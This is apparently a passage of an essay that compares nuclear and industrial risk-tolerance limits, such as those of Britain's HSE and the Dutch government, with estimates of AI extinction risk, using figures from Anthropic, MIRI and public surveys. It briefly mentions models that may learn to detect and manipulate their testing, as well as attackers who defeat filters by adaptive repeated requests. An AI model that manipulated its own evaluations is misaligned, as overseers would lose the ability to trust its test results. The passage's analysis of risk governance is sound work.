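Engineers can estimate how often a pump will fail from records of other pumps. The worst harms from AI have few precedents, so analysts rely on risk models and expert opinion. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail, so an AI risk analyst is even more likely than a reactor engineer to overlook an important danger.

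One remedy is to divide a harm into steps and ask different experts about each. For a biological attack, the steps might be planning it, acquiring the organism, growing enough of it, preparing it for use and releasing it. No single expert sees the total, which makes it harder to steer the result towards a convenient figure. But errors multiply if the experts all lean the same way. If the true chance of success is 60% at each of the five steps but every expert says 50%, the estimate for the whole attack is about 3% when it should be about 8%. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a group skilled enough to grow an organism is probably better than average at preparing it.

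Adversaries who adapt are a harder problem. Unlike a failing pump, people who want a weapon will keep trying different requests until one works, and may then publish it. Filters that stopped 90% of dangerous requests on Monday could stop almost none on Tuesday, which in the example raises the added risk from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200 a year. A yearly frequency is a poor description of a danger that can change so much within a week. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it will always meet its own standard against "continually adaptive attackers". It makes a similar reservation about its models, which may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing".

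Even a figure calculated in good faith may then mislead, because 0.0005 looks like a measurement when it is the product of three guesses. Koessler and colleagues feared that companies could exploit this uncertainty to produce the results they wanted, with an "added veneer of plausibility".

These are good reasons not to let a company release a model just because its estimate is below a limit, but weaker reasons for describing the risk only in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states in its headings that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning dangerous aims throughout a model's behaviour that Anthropic has not detected, is "very unlikely", and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Without numbers, these phrases could mean very different probabilities. Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 100, the chance that such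 misalignment exists and goes unmitigated is 1 in 250. If it means 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1 in 25,000. Two readers could accept both headings and still disagree a hundredfold about the danger. Publishing a numerical range would at least show them that they disagreed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, rejects the idea that AI has "some fixed, random probability of disaster", because the risk depends on how developers build their systems and how societies govern them. This is a good reason not to treat any single forecast as inevitable, but it does not count against setting a tolerance, which is meant to influence those choices. The risk at Canvey Island also depended on choices, and the engineers could estimate it with and without the improvements they wanted.

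Koessler and colleagues suggested a use for risk thresholds that requires less accurate estimates. Crossing a threshold could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests with outside evaluators, rather than automatically stop the release. If the estimate were ten times too high, the company would lose some time, but if it were ten times too low, the company would not have to take any of these steps. For that reason, they wanted to keep capability thresholds as well.

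## Applying the older criteria to frontier AI

The main AI companies have not published a maximum acceptable probability of disaster, but HSE and the Dutch government have, so anyone with an estimate of the danger from AI can compare it with their limits. The calculations here are illustrations, because both authorities wrote their limits for plants and the people living near them, and neither has applied them to AI.

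### The limit for one person

If an event kills everyone, each person's individual risk is the same as the probability of the event. HSE's limit for the public would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of human extinction each year, or about 1 in 1,000 over a decade.

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, put the odds of human extinction within ten years at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Averaged over the decade, 10% is about 1% a year, which is HSE's figure for a solitary weekend rock climber and roughly 100 times HSE's limit.

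| Chance that AI kills everyone | Average per year | Compared with the British limit | Compared with the Dutch limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in ten years | about 1 in 100 | 100 times over | 10,000 times over |
| 10% in a century | about 1 in 1,000 | 10 times over | 1,000 times over |
| 1 in 1,000 in ten years | 1 in 10,000 | exactly at it | 100 times over |
| 1 in 100,000 in ten years | 1 in a million | a hundredth of it | exactly at it |

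An average does not show when the risk is highest. Hubinger judged current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), so most of the 10% presumably comes from later, more capable systems. The risk could be within HSE's limit this year and exceed it by far more than a hundredfold in 2032. A regulator would therefore have to apply the limit to the next model before anyone built it.

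Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgement, not the result of a quantified risk assessment, and could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. But even if it is 100 times too high, the risk is only just at the limit. Anyone who says that AI meets the British standard has to be confident that the chance of extinction this decade is below 1 in 1,000, which is also a strong claim.

Even a risk at the limit would be enormous, because a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of extinction means an average of 800,000 deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. HSE could accept 1 in 10,000 as a ceiling because it expected very few people to face that much risk, and most neighbours of a plant to face far less. An AI extinction risk at the ceiling would expose everyone to that level. The individual limit is therefore a very lenient test for AI, and failing it is much more informative than passing it.

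### The lines for large accidents

The criterion lines were meant to deal with accidents that kill many people at once. Putting 8 billion deaths into the two formulas gives

British line: 0.01 / 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in a trillion a year

Dutch line: 0.001 / 8,000,000,000² ≈ 2 in 10²³ a year.

These results mean very little. HSE fixed its line at 50 deaths, and the calculation extends it to an event 160 million times larger. The British and Dutch results differ by a factor of about 80 billion, mainly because the Dutch line is steeper.

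Another problem with the British line is that a technology used all over the world could not meet it, just as cars and kitchen gas could not. With a slope of −1, frequency multiplied by deaths always comes to 0.01, so the line allows an average of one death a century from accidents of a given size, however large they are. That may be reasonable for one chemical works beside a town. British officials could scale up a port's allowance to the whole country by tonnage, but AI has no obvious equivalent of tonnage.

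No one could tell whether an AI system met a limit of 1 in a trillion. A count of deaths also leaves out the generations who would never be born, which some people think is the worst part of extinction.

The individual limit avoids these difficulties because it concerns how much danger one person should have to bear from a hazard, regardless of how many others would die with her. HSE's choice of 1 in 10,000 is as open to dispute here as it was for reactors, but applying it to extinction does not require extrapolating a line far beyond the accidents it was made for.

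### Whether people already tolerate a comparable risk

HSE justified its limits mainly by comparing them with dangerous jobs and everyday accidents. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, makes the same kind of comparison for AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for warning about superintelligence. In a well-run American refinery, managers routinely accept at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. NASA accepts a much higher risk, a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on each mission, and the actual failure rate of crewed launches is closer to 1 in 100.

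The risk of a crewed space launch is about the same as Hubinger's estimate of the annual risk from AI. But astronauts know the odds and volunteer, so spaceflight is a poor precedent for a risk to people who have never used a chatbot.

There is one precedent for a limit on the chance of killing everyone. During the Manhattan Project, some physicists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. According to MIRI, Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the probability was above 3 in a million. That figure is about 30 times stricter than HSE's yearly limit. It was one scientist's private condition, which the public never discussed, and the physicists could calculate the answer from laws they understood. But it is relevant to the argument that a careful AI company must keep going because a less careful one might overtake it. Compton set a probability at which he would stop,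 even though leaving might have helped Nazi Germany get the bomb first.

Governments have kept nuclear weapons for eighty years, although a nuclear war might kill billions, but this does not show that the people exposed to the risk found it tolerable. The continued operation of Canvey's plants did not show that the islanders found their risk tolerable either.

### Whether there has been a Canvey study for AI

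Canvey's residents were suspicious of HSE's report, but they and their MP could dispute particular figures because HSE had published its estimates. MIRI found no major AI company that had published a concrete estimate of the risk remaining after its precautions. The public argument in September 2026 was therefore partly about motives. Axios reported that many people treated Hubinger's post as a blunder or as an attempt to sell Anthropic's products through fear.

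An AI study could draw on existing methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies techniques from the nuclear and aerospace industries to help assessors trace how an AI system could harm society. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts similar techniques and treats a model's test scores as one input to the risk calculation, whereas companies mostly publish the scores without the rest of the calculation.

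At a workshop that the OECD and the UK's AI Security Institute held during the AI Action Summit, participants disagreed about whether anyone could complete the calculation. They included nuclear and aviation specialists and staff from Google DeepMind, Meta and the EU's AI Office. According to the OECD's *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, some doubted that AI could have probabilistic limits like aviation's, because the systems keep changing, have many uses and have produced few past incidents to learn from. Others objected that nuclear power had also been new when people first discussed limits for it.

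The objection has some force. Farmer proposed his line in 1967, about a decade after Britain's first nuclear power station opened. But engineers had used similar pumps and valves for years before putting them in reactors, so they had records for at least some of the steps in an accident. The history therefore supports discussing a limit early more than trusting the first estimates. The first Canvey report may have overstated the danger, but it was still valuable because critics could see the figures.

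The list of improvements may be harder to copy. Engineers could work out how much spilled oil a higher wall would hold back. MIRI roughly guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5%, the lower of two median answers in a 2023 survey of AI experts, both measures together would leave a risk between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 20,000. No test or accident record supports these factors, and the range would be wider if it included the uncertainty about the 5%.

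Touzet and colleagues suggest a way to rely less on such estimates. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probabilities with deterministic requirements, which a system must satisfy however unlikely the event. A reactor, for instance, has to withstand certain accidents even if an analyst calculates that they will almost never happen. They want the same combination for AI. But developers train a model on data instead of designing each part, so they can seldom guarantee what it will do, and Touzet and colleagues call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until such systems exist, AI will lack much of the established engineering practice that HSE's inspectors considered more important than the calculated probability.

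### One limit for all the companies together

HSE's limit applies to each large plant separately. This protects people reasonably well because most live near at most one hazardous plant. But an AI system that could cause extinction would endanger everyone, whichever company built it, so a limit meant to protect each person would have to apply to the industry as a whole.

Hubinger's estimate presumably covers all developers, whereas HSE's limit applies to a single plant, so comparing them directly overstates how far AI exceeds the limit. If ten companies contributed equally to the risk, each would be responsible for about 0.1% a year, which is still ten times the limit.

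Someone would have to divide an industry-wide allowance among companies. Sharing an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 equally among ten companies would give each 1 in 100,000, and an eleventh could enter only if the others gave up part of their share. HSE abandoned a similar allowance for reactors, even though it regulated every reactor in the country. No regulator has authority over AI developers in both the United States and China.

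Many AI organisations avoid the problem by considering only marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which contrasts AI's thresholds with Britain's nuclear limits, reports that developers choose different baselines. Suppose that existing models already carry a 1% chance of extinction a year. A new model that adds 0.01% would increase the total by only a hundredth, but that addition alone equals the most that HSE would allow.

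### Who is exposed and who benefits

Unlike an accident at Canvey, extinction would kill everyone, including the developers and their children, so the familiar complaint that the owners live safely somewhere else does not apply. But the developers chose the work and earn money from it, which is why HSE allowed workers ten times as much risk as the public. Hubinger's estimate is about ten times even the workers' limit. People in countries with no AI company face the same risk but cannot vote where the companies are based.

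The hoped-for benefits of frontier AI are also much larger than those of a refinery. Medicines regulators weigh benefits against risks of death, and a cancer patient may accept side effects that would be intolerable in a headache drug. AI's supporters could ask regulators to weigh its benefits and risks in the same way. However, a patient can refuse a drug and bears the risk herself if she takes it, while frontier AI could endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

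*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth. The answer depends mainly on relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. At a value of 1, making people a hundred times richer benefits them twice as much as making them ten times richer. At a value of 2, the tenfold increase already provides 90% of the benefit that any amount of income could bring, and the hundredfold increase provides 99%. The planner therefore accepts very little extinction risk at values above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. At 1 or below, the planner accepts more risk, and faster growth noticeably raises the amount.

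This is useful because it shows that a promise of unlimited wealth need not justify a large risk. But a planner who adds up everyone's gains has already assumed the right to decide for them. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) objects that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. It argues that the risk tolerances they favour are skewed by a supposed arms race and speculative dangers, and that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable requires democratic deliberation. By contrast, it credits the early nuclear risk analyses with establishing limits that society accepted. That gives the nuclear industry too much credit, since few people commented on HSE's limits. But HSE did not sell reactors, and it had to defend its figures at an inquiry, which no AI company has had to do.

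### Whether anyone could enforce further reductions

HSE called a risk tolerable only if someone was controlling it properly. Axios reported that Hubinger said Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. If that is right, superintelligence would fail HSE's test at any non-negligible probability of harm.

The British duty to keep reducing risk even below the limit would also demand a great deal of AI companies. A precaution that lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in a million would avert an average of 8,000 deaths a year. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million per death, that precaution would be worth £8 billion a year, or £80 billion with a disproportion factor of ten. Few precautions cost that much, so a company could hardly ever refuse one on grounds of cost, but it could easily dispute whether the precaution would achieve a reduction of 1 in a million,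 because nobody can measure such a change.

The benefit also depends on whose lives the regulator counts. Britain has about 70 million people, so a regulator that counted only them would value the same precaution at £70 million a year. Each country would then require much less safety than the benefit to the whole world would justify, even if every national regulator did its job well.

Someone would still have to enforce the duty. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan of the think tank International Center for Future Generations, compares nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. In all four, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk, companies have to prove that their products meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking. The numbers vary between countries. American operators must keep each reactor's chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 a year, and France's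 threshold is ten times stricter. In AI, Behrens and Özcan found mostly self-governance and voluntary commitments. Their account predates the EU's code of practice and the White House accord, but neither contains an official limit on risk.

Behrens and Özcan also point out that several industries acquired limits surprisingly late, often after a disaster. The United States passed a law on the safety of federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam failed. Canvey was unusual because the study came before any catastrophe on the island, and it is the only one of these examples that a regulator could follow for a danger that could kill everyone.

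### What people say they would tolerate

Layfield wanted public opinion to be the basis for evaluating risk. Most polls about AI measure how worried people are rather than whether they find the risk acceptable. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone may worry about a risk and still think it worth taking, or be unconcerned because they believe it does not exist.

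A survey of 933 Australians comes closer to asking about tolerance. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, paraphrases the questions and reports these answers:

| What the survey asked about | Result |
|---|---|
| How safe AI should be | 94% expected it to meet or exceed the standards of commercial aviation |
| A 1% catastrophic risk, in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not accept it |
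| A ten-year delay to advanced AI, to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5% | 80% would support it |
| A 50-year delay | A majority would support it |

The first answer seems to imply a very strict limit, but it is hard to turn into a number. Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight, so a person who flies ten times a year runs a yearly risk of 1 in 3 million. Air crashes kill about 150 people a year, however, which makes the yearly risk about 1 in 53 million when averaged over the world's population. Respondents who wanted AI to be as safe as flying could have meant either figure, or just that flying feels safe.

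Noetel's headline comparison shows how much the choice of standard matters. By the lowest estimate in the article, AI is 4,000 times riskier than aviation. If that multiple applies to the 150 deaths, it gives 600,000 deaths a year, or an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 for each person. This risk is within HSE's limit for the public, even though the number of deaths is shocking.

The second answer suggests more tolerance of risk. If half rejected a 1% risk, the other half accepted it or were unsure, even though 1% in a single year would be 100 times HSE's limit. Assuming both questions went to the whole sample, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as aviation but did not reject a 1% chance of catastrophe. They may have been inconsistent, or they may have thought, as Fischhoff and his colleagues would expect, that a cure for climate change and 20 more years of life justified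 a risk they would not otherwise take.

The question about delay is the most useful because it offers an alternative. The choice is closer than the 80% suggests. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a ten-year delay would mean 300 million more deaths. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save an average of 360 million, so the delay would be slightly better even under this very optimistic assumption about AI. If a catastrophe would kill one person in ten, the delay would save an average of only 36 million and be much worse than not delaying. Respondents could not make this comparison unless the survey included the catastrophe's death toll.

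Behaviour is also an unclear guide to whether people accept a risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Voters may have tolerated the risk, as Starr might have inferred, but they may equally have felt that voting would make no difference or had more immediate concerns, such as paying the rent.

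Opinions may also change once people hear the arguments. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Many of those new to the subject gave higher estimates of the danger afterwards. The audience chose to attend and Soares co-wrote the book, so the result is weak evidence about the general public. Still, it suggests that a limit based on one survey could be out of date after a few months of news coverage.

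These surveys therefore provide only weak support for any particular number. They could still count against a limit far from what people say they want, and a survey that stated the period, the number of deaths and the alternatives would be better evidence than HSE ever had. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for structured public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, which no major jurisdiction has yet undertaken. It cites the process that produced aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as a model, but describes that process as a consensus of experts.

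People have been much clearer about who should set the standard. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Only 23% of the Australians surveyed trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.
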